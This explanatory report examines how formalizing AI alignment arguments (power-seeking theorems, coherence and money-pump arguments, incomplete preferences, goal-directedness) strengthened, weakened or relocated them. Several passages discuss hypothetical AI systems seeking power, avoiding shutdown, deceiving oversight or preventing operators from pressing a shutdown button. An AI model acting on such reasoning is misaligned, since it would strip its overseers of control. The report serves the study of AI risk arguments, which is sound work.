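# What formalization revealed about informal AI alignment arguments

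## What it means to formalize an alignment argument

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Many of the field's best-known arguments are older than the systems people now apply them to, and were developed in ordinary language by philosophers, computer scientists and amateurs in books, essays and forum posts. One is that a capable agent with almost any goal will seek power. Another is that a trained system may behave well only until it no longer has to. Researchers later formalized several of these arguments, which means they restated them as definitions, theorems or experiments with explicit assumptions.

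A theorem shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. Writing those assumptions down often reveals a hidden assumption, a premise that the informal argument relied on but nobody had stated. The original argument may then look better or worse, or it may turn out that people were really disagreeing about that assumption.

### An example with a missing premise

Suppose a company trains a robot to carry boxes through a warehouse and gives it one point for each box. An engineer worries that the trained robot will drive fast past people, because training rewards points and driving fast earns more of them.

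To formalize the worry, suppose a trip takes one minute at high speed and two minutes at low speed. A fast trip past a worker ends in a collision with probability *p*, and each collision stops the robot for *c* minutes. A fast trip past a worker therefore takes 1 + *pc* minutes on average, against 2 minutes for a slow one. Over a long shift, fast driving earns more points only if *pc* is less than 1. With one collision in a hundred trips and a stop of 30 minutes, *pc* is 0.3, so fast driving earns more and the worry is justified. If the company takes the robot out of service for four hours after every collision, *pc* is 2.4 and slow driving earns more. The engineer had assumed, without noticing, that the robot would lose few points from collisions.

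The calculation identifies the way of driving that earns the most points, but the engineer was worried about a trained robot. Applying the result to that robot also requires a bridge premise, a claim that the formal object describes the real system. Here the bridge premise is that training finds the highest-scoring way of driving, or something close to it. If the company kept workers out of the aisles during training, the robot had no chance to learn how to drive near them, and we can't predict from the value of *pc* how it will do so.

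Published arguments have gaps of the same kind. In a well-known statement, Nick Bostrom wrote that certain instrumental values would help agents reach a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims in this statement. The first is that something would help an agent reach its goals, which is a fact about the goals. The second is that the agent will pursue it, which is a prediction about behaviour and depends on what else the agent cares about. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it.

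The warehouse model also assumes that the robot has exactly two speeds, which the engineer's argument never needed. If the robot instead has a continuous range of speeds, and the risk of collision rises with speed, the sharp switch at *pc* = 1 disappears. The best speed then lies somewhere between the extremes and falls as *c* grows. The switch was therefore an artefact of allowing only two speeds. The cost of a collision matters in both versions because the engineer's argument depends on it. A critic who wants to damage the informal argument, and not just one model of it, has to refute a premise like this one, which every reasonable version needs.

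### The basic concepts

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation. If an aisle can be clear or occupied, and the robot can drive fast or slow in each case, it has four possible policies, such as "fast when clear, slow when occupied."

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so if the robot's brakes wear out with use, the state has to include the wear.

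A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, such as 1 to "box delivered" and 0 to every other state. In most models, later rewards count for less, according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A policy that leads through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … has the value R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the value.

An *optimal policy* obtains the highest possible expected reward for a given reward function. When *pc* is 0.3, the robot's optimal policy is to drive fast everywhere. A policy can be optimal and still injure people if the reward function doesn't penalize injuries.

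A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome an agent might face, and an *expected utility maximizer* always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. For example, a commuter might assign 10 to a dry walk, 6 to a bus ride and 0 to a wet walk. If the chance of rain is 50%, walking averages 5, so she takes the bus. A utility function differs from a reward function, which a designer writes down as part of the task, in that it describes how the agent ranks outcomes, wherever that ranking came from.

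*Gradient descent* is the usual method for training a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The method measures the network's error, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect it, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. For example, with a single parameter *w* that starts at 0, an error of (*w* − 3)², and a step size of 0.1, *w* moves to 0.6, then 1.08, and so on towards 3. In a large network, the procedure still follows only the local slope, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the best possible setting.

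*Inductive bias* is the tendency of a training method to prefer some solutions among those that fit the training data equally well. The points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) fit the line y = 2x, which gives 8 at x = 4. They also fit the curve y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which gives 14 at x = 4. Since both fit the data exactly, the method's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

*Description length* is the number of bits it takes to specify a function or program in a chosen language. A million digits that repeat "01" have a very short description, while the record of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. The length depends on the language, because something that has a single symbol in one language can take a page to spell out in another.

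A *measure* is a rule that assigns weight to sets of possibilities, and without one the word "most" has no definite meaning. For example, among all squares with sides of up to one metre, half have sides under 50 centimetres if equal ranges of side length get equal weight, but only a quarter do if equal ranges of area get equal weight. Several alignment arguments depend on a claim about "most" possibilities. In the debate over whether AI systems will scheme, meaning behave well in training as a means to a goal of their own, people disagree about whether ignorance justifies equal weights.

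### Strengthened, weakened or relocated

We can judge what formalization did to an argument by listing everything we must add to the theorem or experiment to reach the original conclusion, including bridge premises. We then ask what independent evidence there is for each item that the informal version left unstated.

An argument is *strengthened* if the evidence supports all of the new premises, or if the proof shows that the argument doesn't need them. It is *weakened* if the evidence goes against a premise it needs, or if a counterexample breaks one of its steps. It is *relocated* if nobody has proved or measured whether a new premise holds, because whether to believe the conclusion then depends on a question that people were not asking before.

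The engineer's argument could end in any of these ways. It is strengthened if maintenance records show that collisions stop the robot for five minutes and tests show that robots trained this way drive close to the optimum. Records of four-hour stops would weaken it. If the stops are short but nobody has observed a trained robot near people, the argument is relocated to the bridge premise, and the next useful step is to observe one there.

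The verdict on the argument doesn't settle whether its conclusion is true. The robot may still speed past workers for another reason, such as a faulty sensor.

### Why people wanted formal versions

Much of the early mathematical work on alignment came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the reasons for this work in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a fictional dialogue on MIRI's website. It is set in a world that has aeroplanes but no Newtonian mechanics or calculus. Beth works at an institute that wants to know how to aim a rocket at the Moon. Alfonso, a sceptic, cannot see why her colleagues spend their time on an imaginary cannonball fired so that it circles a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere.

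Beth knows that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. She replies that anyone who could land a rocket there would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that no one can solve it. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an earlier essay version of the analogy, sets a comparable benchmark for AI. If researchers could program a hypothetical computer to reliably achieve a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, a large share of alignment research would be complete.

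Beth also wants claims precise enough to be proven wrong. She describes people who bring her an enormous flowchart of gears and rudders and answer any difficulty she raises by saying that their rocket won't do that. Their designs are too vague to refute. In a shared formal framework, one person can claim that a design does one thing in a given scenario, a colleague can show that it does another, and both can build on that result. She expects no guarantees from this, but she thinks a proof that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum gives people something they can add steering jets to, and a chance of success above zero.

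The analogy makes this case look stronger than it is. Readers know that the cannonball was the right problem because Newton's mechanics did lead to the Moon, but Beth does not know this and admits that the problem may turn out not to matter. Theorems about a vacuum are also useful to rocket engineers because space is very nearly a vacuum. The equivalent for AI would be evidence that trained systems resemble the idealized agents of the mathematics, which no analogy can provide.

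The economist Tyler Cowen wanted models for a different purpose, to let outsiders check the argument. By April 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had argued, in prose, that natural selection would probably favour AIs over humans. Cowen's reply on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), points out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models and asks why Hendrycks had not used one before reaching such an extreme conclusion. The next month Cowen repeated the complaint on the podcast EconTalk. According to the episode description, reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that people worried about AI risk need to make a more convincing case. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, quotes him as saying that COVID and climate change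 have models that anyone can inspect and that people test against data, but that on existential risk from AI "there isn't a single model done".

Theorems about power-seeking agents had appeared in 2015 and 2021, so Cowen's claim was too strong if taken literally. But he had a point, because those theorems describe idealized agents, and he was asking for a model of the whole process by which the world is supposed to end, preferably one that data could contradict.

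Several people tried to meet Cowen's request. One commenter under the forum post had built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception exceeds human oversight. By the commenter's account, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Ely and Szentes (2024), models a market in which machines that distort production in favour of more machines can displace machines that produce efficiently. When AI systems are not perfectly transparent, consumption falls to catastrophic levels in the model's only stable competitive equilibrium. A Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2023) welcomed an early version as a model "of some of these claims" at last, then suggested an assumption that could be relaxed.

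This is an example of relocation, because Hendrycks's broad claim about selection has become conditional. Its relevance to real markets now depends in part on how transparent AI systems are, and also on what the market selects for. Cowen remains unpersuaded on the second point. In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he judges the selection pressures on AI models to be relatively benign, with military buyers as the major exception. Even there he expects the pressure to favour obedience, so the danger would come from the people who give the orders.

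Another reply, the forum post *A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk*, starts from a textbook model of exchange. Consumers own stocks of goods, trade them at market prices, and always prefer more of any good to less. One consumer is a superintelligent AI, which chooses *k* to be 0 or 1 before trading begins. If *k* = 0, the AI's budget is the value of its own goods. If *k* = 1, it kills everyone else and its budget is the value of all the goods in the economy. The theorem is that an equilibrium with *k* = 1 always exists and that no other equilibrium gives the AI higher utility. The proof is short, because an agent that already consumes everything cannot do better.

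The post concedes that adding the option feels "almost like cheating". The objections it lists next are more useful, because each names a premise that the theorem assumes: that the AI would be able to kill everyone, that its developers would fail to give it a utility function that rules this out, and that a real system would behave like a utility maximizer. The post defends these premises in prose, so here too the informal argument moves into the defense of the premises.

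A looser kind of formalization keeps the premises in English and assigns them probabilities, which are still matters of judgement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the case for risk from power-seeking AI into six steps, from the feasibility of powerful agents to the claim that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* builds his decomposition into a probabilistic computer model and extends it. Readers can identify which step they doubt and see how that doubt changes the overall risk estimate.

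### The worry about answering an easier question

Another commenter under *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* rejected the request, calling any mathematical modelling at this stage a "pretense of knowledge" because nobody knows which technical paths AI will take, or what preferences an advanced system would start with and how they would change. A model has to make assumptions about these unknowns, and whoever builds it will tend to choose ones that make the mathematics tractable. Readers may then mistake the precision of the result for knowledge about the world.

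The exchange model has no production, which keeps it close to a standard textbook result. But without production, people are worth nothing to the AI beyond the goods they hold. A reader of *A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk* noticed this and asked for a version in which the other agents can make things, since the AI might then get more by leaving them alive. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether living people would be worth more to an AI than their resources, and by leaving out production, the model assumes they would not be.

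Thorstad finds the same problem in much more sophisticated mathematics and calls it "premise shifting". The theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 concern agents that keep their options open and therefore tend to avoid shutdown. The case for catastrophe depends on a different claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. As a step towards that claim, Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. "Power" in their theorems means the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Thorstad remarks that an agent can seek power in that sense to benefit humanity or save the whales.

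Thorstad could find this gap only because Turner and colleagues had defined their terms exactly, which counts in favour of formalizing. An essay that uses "power" in both senses is much harder to criticize precisely. The harm comes when people repeat the theorem without its definitions, and Turner himself has since rejected how others used his results. Thorstad's remedy is to add assumptions to the models. He argues that a result about most reward functions supports a prediction about a given agent only if we also assume something about how that agent learns and the environment in which it trains.

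## Does avoiding exploitation require a utility function?

Many formal results about dangerous AI describe agents that maximize expected utility. Developers do not write a utility function into a chatbot, so anyone who applies these results to real systems needs a reason to expect that capable AIs will behave as if they had one. The usual reason is that any other kind of agent would sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return. Set out in steps, the argument is:

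1. Capable agents avoid sure losses.
2. Agents that avoid sure losses maximize expected utility.
3. Therefore, capable agents maximize expected utility.

An agent suffers a *sure loss* when it could have made other choices that would have left it better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy. An agent counts as maximizing utility if its choices fit some utility function and some set of probabilities, even if it doesn't calculate utilities.

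The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued along these lines in 2007. The best-known statement of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which appeals to a large family of "coherence theorems". Yudkowsky argues that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must be defeating its own purposes somewhere. His own examples are informal, and he concedes in a footnote that mathematicians would not accept any of them as a proof.

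### A money pump

Yudkowsky's first example is a person who prefers onion to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utility function fits these preferences, because giving each preferred topping a higher number would require onion's number to be higher than itself.

A customer is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and pays one cent to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers her two free swaps, first from pineapple to onion and then from onion to mushroom, and she accepts each one. She now has the mushroom slice she would have had anyway and one cent less. A hundred rounds would cost her a dollar. Philosophers call a series of offers like this a *money pump*.

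The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the victim treats every choice as her last. If she looked at the whole series of offers first, she could see that she was about to pay for something she already had. A convincing money pump therefore has to work on agents that know every offer in advance.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem about expected utility. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. An agent's preferences fit some utility function, in the sense that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

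- *Completeness*: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with some probability and otherwise Z to a gamble that gives Y with the same probability and otherwise Z.
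- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

We can find utilities for the commuter from the previous section by setting a dry walk at 1 and a wet walk at 0, then asking what chance of a dry walk would make her indifferent between walking and taking the bus. If her answer is 60%, the bus gets 0.6. But she might have no preference either way at any chance between 50% and 70%. Then no single number is right for the bus, which is a case the completeness axiom rules out.

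The theorem identifies which preferences have a utility function. It doesn't involve trades or losses, so it doesn't show what happens to an agent whose preferences lack one. To get from the theorem to a prediction about AI, someone has to show that an agent loses something by violating each axiom.

Yudkowsky tries to show that violating independence makes an agent exploitable, using a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference means the utility of $1 million is more than 0.9 times that of $5 million, and the second means it is less than 0.9 times.

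The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip, where heads pays nothing and tails lets the person play. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects the $1 million version or the $5 million version. Before the flip, the person pays a cent to move the switch to $5 million. The coin lands tails, she now prefers the certain $1 million, and she pays another cent to move the switch back. She would have been two cents richer if she had left it alone. Here too, a person who foresaw the second payment could refuse the first.

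Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) checks the theorems that people in AI safety had cited to argue that an agent that avoids losses must maximize expected utility. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem do not mention losses. Cox's theorem is only about beliefs. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. For example, someone who gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70% will value a bet that returns 0.8 apples either way at 1.04 apples, so he will trade a whole apple for it and lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands.

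That leaves Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky calls the real argument. It shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. But as Thornley points out, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. Omohundro's paper also left out completeness.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed Thornley's title in the comments and offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for switching from any situation to any other. If it would pay 3 cents to go from X to Y and 2 cents to go from Y to Z, it must demand at least 5 cents to go from Z back to X. Otherwise a trader can profit by trading it around the loop. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles, and Shah himself noted that having a price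 for every switch assumes completeness. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics, but Shah still thought it unfair to call the usual summaries false for leaving out an assumption, since any English summary of a theorem leaves some out.

### Options that an agent cannot compare

Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to do something when it faces two options, because there are two ways to lack a preference. A person who is *indifferent* between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. But if she is choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may prefer neither, and still prefer neither after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. No utility function can describe it by giving the options equal numbers, because the album would need the same number as both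 the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, and she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

Philosophers have built a money pump for such gaps. Call the egg with a dollar A, the egg alone A-minus, and the album B. She prefers A to A-minus but can't compare B with either. She starts with A, and a dealer offers to trade her B for it. Since she doesn't prefer A to B, she may accept. He then offers her A-minus for B, and she may accept that too. She has lost a dollar, even though she knew about both offers from the start.

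Unlike the pizza eater's preferences, hers allowed each trade but did not require it. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she gave up earlier. Once she has given up A, this rule forbids A-minus, so she keeps the album and has given up nothing she prefers to it.

The rule would be a poor solution if it sometimes made her act against her own preferences. Thornley proves that it never does if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has given up X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. She has to take Z, which goes against her preferences only if she prefers Y to Z. But then Z is also worse than X, so she would have foreseen that giving up X could only leave her worse off, and she would have kept it. If she lacks the knowledge or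 the foresight, Thornley says, we can blame the loss on that and not on her preferences.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson is the main defender of the opposite view. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he argues that rationality requires all four axioms. He claims to have compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but claims less for continuity. Much of his argument depends on completeness because, as Thornley notes, his pumps for the other axioms assume it. An agent with gaps in its preferences therefore escapes those pumps too, unless someone can rebuild them without that assumption.

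A defender of completeness could object that the rule depends on the past. Someone who gave up the egg and the dollar must now keep her album, while someone who never had them may swap hers for the egg, even though both face the same choice. If a rational agent ignores options that are no longer available, the rule is wrong to treat them differently. But Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while the argument about AI depends on a prediction of what AI systems will do. An AI system with a record of its earlier choices could follow the rule whether or not doing so is rational.

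### Would an agent fill in its own gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences miss good trades even if they refuse bad ones, and would therefore have a reason to complete their preferences. Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier.

In their example, two people, John and David, share a pizza and change the topping only when both want to. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

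Suppose that over 100 evenings they get mushroom 40 times, anchovy 40 and pepperoni 20. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability, chosen so that, on average, ten evenings move from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni. They would then expect mushroom 30 times, anchovy 40 and pepperoni 30, which both of them prefer. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such improvements are available until the pair behaves like a single agent with a utility function. They expect a single agent with gaps in its preferences to change itself in the same way.

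The weak point is how John and David use their vetoes. They lose out because they judge each offer by itself. If they knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow the offer of anchovy, they could accept both in turn and go from mushroom to pepperoni without a contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agents are oddly inconsistent, ignoring the future when they trade but planning for it when they sign contracts. They suggest that the model could still describe a system whose preferences were set beforehand by a designer, evolution or gradient descent.

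This makes it an argument about training, and a different one from Yudkowsky's. A capable agent that plans ahead may have no reason to complete its preferences, but training might complete them anyway. In this report's terms, the argument has been relocated to the question of whether gradient descent tends to produce complete preferences, which none of these proofs answers.

### Petersen's rule, and whether it completes preferences anyway

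Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) replies formally to Wentworth and Lorell. Petersen requires that the agent's preferences never even permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, which is stricter than requiring that they never force it into a sure loss. Petersen proposes a decision rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans still open to it and keeps those that are acceptable under its preferences. It may then follow any of these plans that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point.

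Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences meets the standard if it follows this rule, even when chance affects the outcome. If the agent makes a new plan at every step, the proof has to assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent reasons backwards from the end, the proof doesn't need this assumption. The agent's preferences also don't have to be fully transitive, as long as no loop of "at least as good as" preferences contains a strict preference. Petersen has since listed a paper on choice without the completeness axiom as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

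This weakens the original argument because it is a counterexample to the premise that agents which avoid sure losses must maximize expected utility. Wentworth objected in the comments that once such an agent has picked a plan, it will behave as if its preferences were complete.

For example, a hospital administrator (a character Yudkowsky also uses) might be able to save either one child or five pensioners in the first year, and either one child or two pensioners in the second. He prefers to save more children and more pensioners, but has no view on how many pensioners count for as much as one child.

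| First year | Second year | Children saved | Pensioners saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Child | 2 | 0 |
| Pensioners | Child | 1 | 5 |
| Pensioners | Pensioners | 0 | 7 |
| Child | Pensioners | 1 | 2 |

The last plan is a sure loss, because the second plan saves as many children and three more pensioners. The other three are acceptable. But if he saves the child in the first year, he also has to save the child in the second, or he ends up with the last plan. He will then have acted exactly like someone who thinks one child counts for at least five pensioners, a view he doesn't hold.

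Petersen answers that the administrator never minded which of the three plans he followed. Anyone who inferred a fixed exchange rate from his choices could predict him wrongly, because he might choose differently if he faced the same two years afresh. Petersen also proves a limit on how far unforeseen options can narrow an agent's choices. Suppose all the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. The agent is then always left with at least as many options to choose freely between as there are groups.

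That limit assumes that an agent who can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. The administrator doesn't fit this assumption. He can compare saving both a child and a pensioner with saving either one alone, but he can't compare saving the child with saving the pensioner. John and David don't fit it either, since they both rank plain cheese below mushroom and below anchovy. For agents like these, each new trade-off can narrow the range of exchange rates that fits their past choices, and a long series could nearly close the gap.

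The dispute matters because Thornley has proposed using preference gaps to make agents safer. His agents would have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, and so no reason to spend resources on influencing the shutdown button. Wentworth fears that such an agent would settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions meant to prevent this, but had not yet worked out formally how an agent meeting them all would behave.

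### Do capable agents avoid sure losses?

The premise that capable agents avoid sure losses has had less attention, but it isn't secure either. Yudkowsky says that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He argues that if a powerful AI goes in circles because the alternative is too hard to calculate, humans won't be able to see it, so from our point of view it may make sense to treat the AI as coherent. But we wouldn't see the owner of the wedding album lose anything either, and no utility function describes her preferences. An observer who notices no losses therefore can't tell whether a utility function describes the agent's preferences.

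Money pumps also need someone to make the offers, so an agent that rarely meets such offers has little to gain from guarding against them. Some systems may not be vulnerable at all. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* observes that coherence arguments apply only to things with preferences that their choices could frustrate. Shah similarly thinks there are plausible reasons to expect AI systems to pursue goals, but that those reasons have to come from something other than coherence.

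The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), rejects both premises. According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, Bales also rejects the claim that we can predict what an expected utility maximizer will do, a claim people need if they want to use the conclusion. For any history of behaviour, there is a utility function that rates it above all others, so we can predict very little from the mere fact that an AI has one.

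## Does having a utility function make a system goal-directed?

Even if every capable AI maximizes expected utility, the arguments for AI risk also require AI systems to be *goal-directed*. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. If its goals differ from ours, such a system might take resources we need or stop us from switching it off. In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that having a utility function gives us no reason to expect such behaviour, because every system has one, including systems that pursue nothing.

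### A utility function for a twitching robot

Any system maximizes expected utility for some utility function. Its policy specifies what it does after every possible history of observations and actions. The utility function can assign 1 to each history in which all of the system's actions follow this policy, and 0 to every other history. The system then always ends up with a history with utility 1, the highest possible value.

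Suppose a robot lies on the floor and jerks its left or right arm once a second. Over three seconds there are eight possible histories. If the robot is wired to jerk left, right, right, it perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven. A robot wired to jerk right, left, left perfectly maximizes a different utility function.

It matters that the utility is assigned to whole histories rather than to individual steps. Shah's own version gave the system one point for each step at which it followed its policy, and a commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction noticed that this can fail when a history can end early. Suppose the robot's policy is to switch itself off in the first second, but to jerk its left arm if it ever finds itself still on. Switching off earns one point and ends the history. Staying on forfeits that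 point but earns one in each of the next two seconds, so the robot would score higher by departing from its policy. Assigning 0 to any history that contains a departure from the policy fixes the problem.

The robot twitches, but it isn't trying to twitch as much as possible. Shah agrees that a very intelligent robot with that aim would be dangerous, since it would have a reason to collect spare parts and keep people away from its power supply. This robot is a random number generator wired to some motors, so it has no such reason. If it breaks down, we can say that its utility function assigned a value of 1 to breaking down at that moment.

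Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes a set of outcomes as given and doesn't restrict what an outcome can be. People who saw danger in the theorem tacitly assumed that outcomes were things like how much money the agent has or how many diamonds exist. But if an outcome can be an entire history, even the pizza eater from the previous section can't be faulted, because she may simply like evenings on which she pays a cent and swaps toppings in a circle.

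Shah still thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI, but his reasons concern the people and processes that build it.

### Restricting utilities to states of the world

An obvious fix is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a single moment. If the robot's arms return to the same position after each jerk, every sequence of jerks leads to the same state, so no utility function over states can rank the sequence left, right, right above any other.

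But a detailed enough snapshot contains traces of the past, such as wear in the robot's joints or marks in the dust. A utility function could assign 1 to snapshots with exactly those traces, so the construction works again. Shah therefore doubts that the restriction helps unless the snapshots are coarse and include only features that humans care about. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that even then a system could be indifferent between all states, which would make anything it does optimal.

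The restriction also excludes ordinary human goals. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot shows whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may have disappeared or been forged.

As a mathematical argument, the repair therefore assumes its conclusion. If a system's utilities depend only on coarse features of the world, then it has preferences about how the world turns out, which is most of what people mean by "goal-directed". The assumption could still be true, but it needs its own evidence.

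One suggestion in the discussion was to treat two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents, such as training or evolution, would distinguish them. Nobody trains a robot to produce one particular sequence of random twitches, so the twitching robot loses its special utility function. Yudkowsky has replied to Shah in a similar way, arguing that training that grades an AI on later results will penalize running in circles and so will remove any preference for exact histories.

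Shah's counterexample weakens the original step from expected utility to goals. The repaired argument is better, but it relies on a premise about how companies train AI, namely that training on results produces systems that care about results. That premise is plausible where developers reward models for completing long tasks, but a theorem about consistent preferences doesn't support it.

John Wentworth objected that it was misleading to say all behaviour maximizes utility, because we often know what a system would do in other circumstances. If a system would choose in a circle, as the pizza eater did, no utility function over the individual options fits. Wentworth expects coherence theorems to make real, falsifiable predictions even about a bacterium that searches for food with limited energy. Shah conceded that the theorems have content once we know what a system would do in other circumstances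 and have settled what counts as an outcome. But he replied that we would then be studying a particular system, while the argument he attacked is supposed to need only the fact that an AI is intelligent.

### A pressure towards goals

Grace argues that Shah's construction proves less than people think. Coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviours more likely. An observer can always invent preferences that fit what a system does, but the system may have different preferences internally, and those may conflict with each other.

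Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than the one it first had for $5. An observer could say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it actually wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a more consistent competitor may replace it.

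Grace expects such corrections to be small. A system that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten or fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to develop a strong preference for one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less effort working against itself, so it will usually pursue its aims more forcefully.

She cautions that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. A system with nothing like preferences may not be subject to it at all. When she and Shah compared positions, they largely agreed that coherence could turn a system with weak goals into one with stronger goals. The earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals, remained unsupported.

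Grace needs preferences that exist separately from behaviour, but she suggests defining a preference as a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo raises the deeper objection that this still defines preferences by behaviour, so it is open to the criticism that it covers every agent. He compares utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. We could prove theorems about health points, and they are clearly related to health, but a surgeon trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not know where to start.

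Grace's example of two parked cars gives a partial answer. The couple in one car are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other are arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect only the second to drive off eventually. This shows that internal conflict can be real and can predict later behaviour, but it doesn't give us a way to find such conflict inside a neural network.

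### Goals as the best explanation

Ronny Fernandez offers a different reply in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepts that every system can be modelled as a utility maximizer and asks when doing so is a good idea. We could predict a chess program by working through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what we would do if we wanted to win. A program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts the twitching robot just as well as one that models the whole world and a utility function, and it is far shorter. On this view, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as a utility maximizer.

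Shah answered that this definition can't by itself be an argument for AI risk. Many of his relatives best understand their laptops as pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. The objection works against a definition that depends on what the observer knows, but is weaker against the version based on the shortest program. Another defense, in a reply under the post, is that the definition is meant to count a mouse as an agent too, and would have failed if it implied that mice are dangerous. On this view, the danger grows with the optimization power of the maximizer that best models the system.

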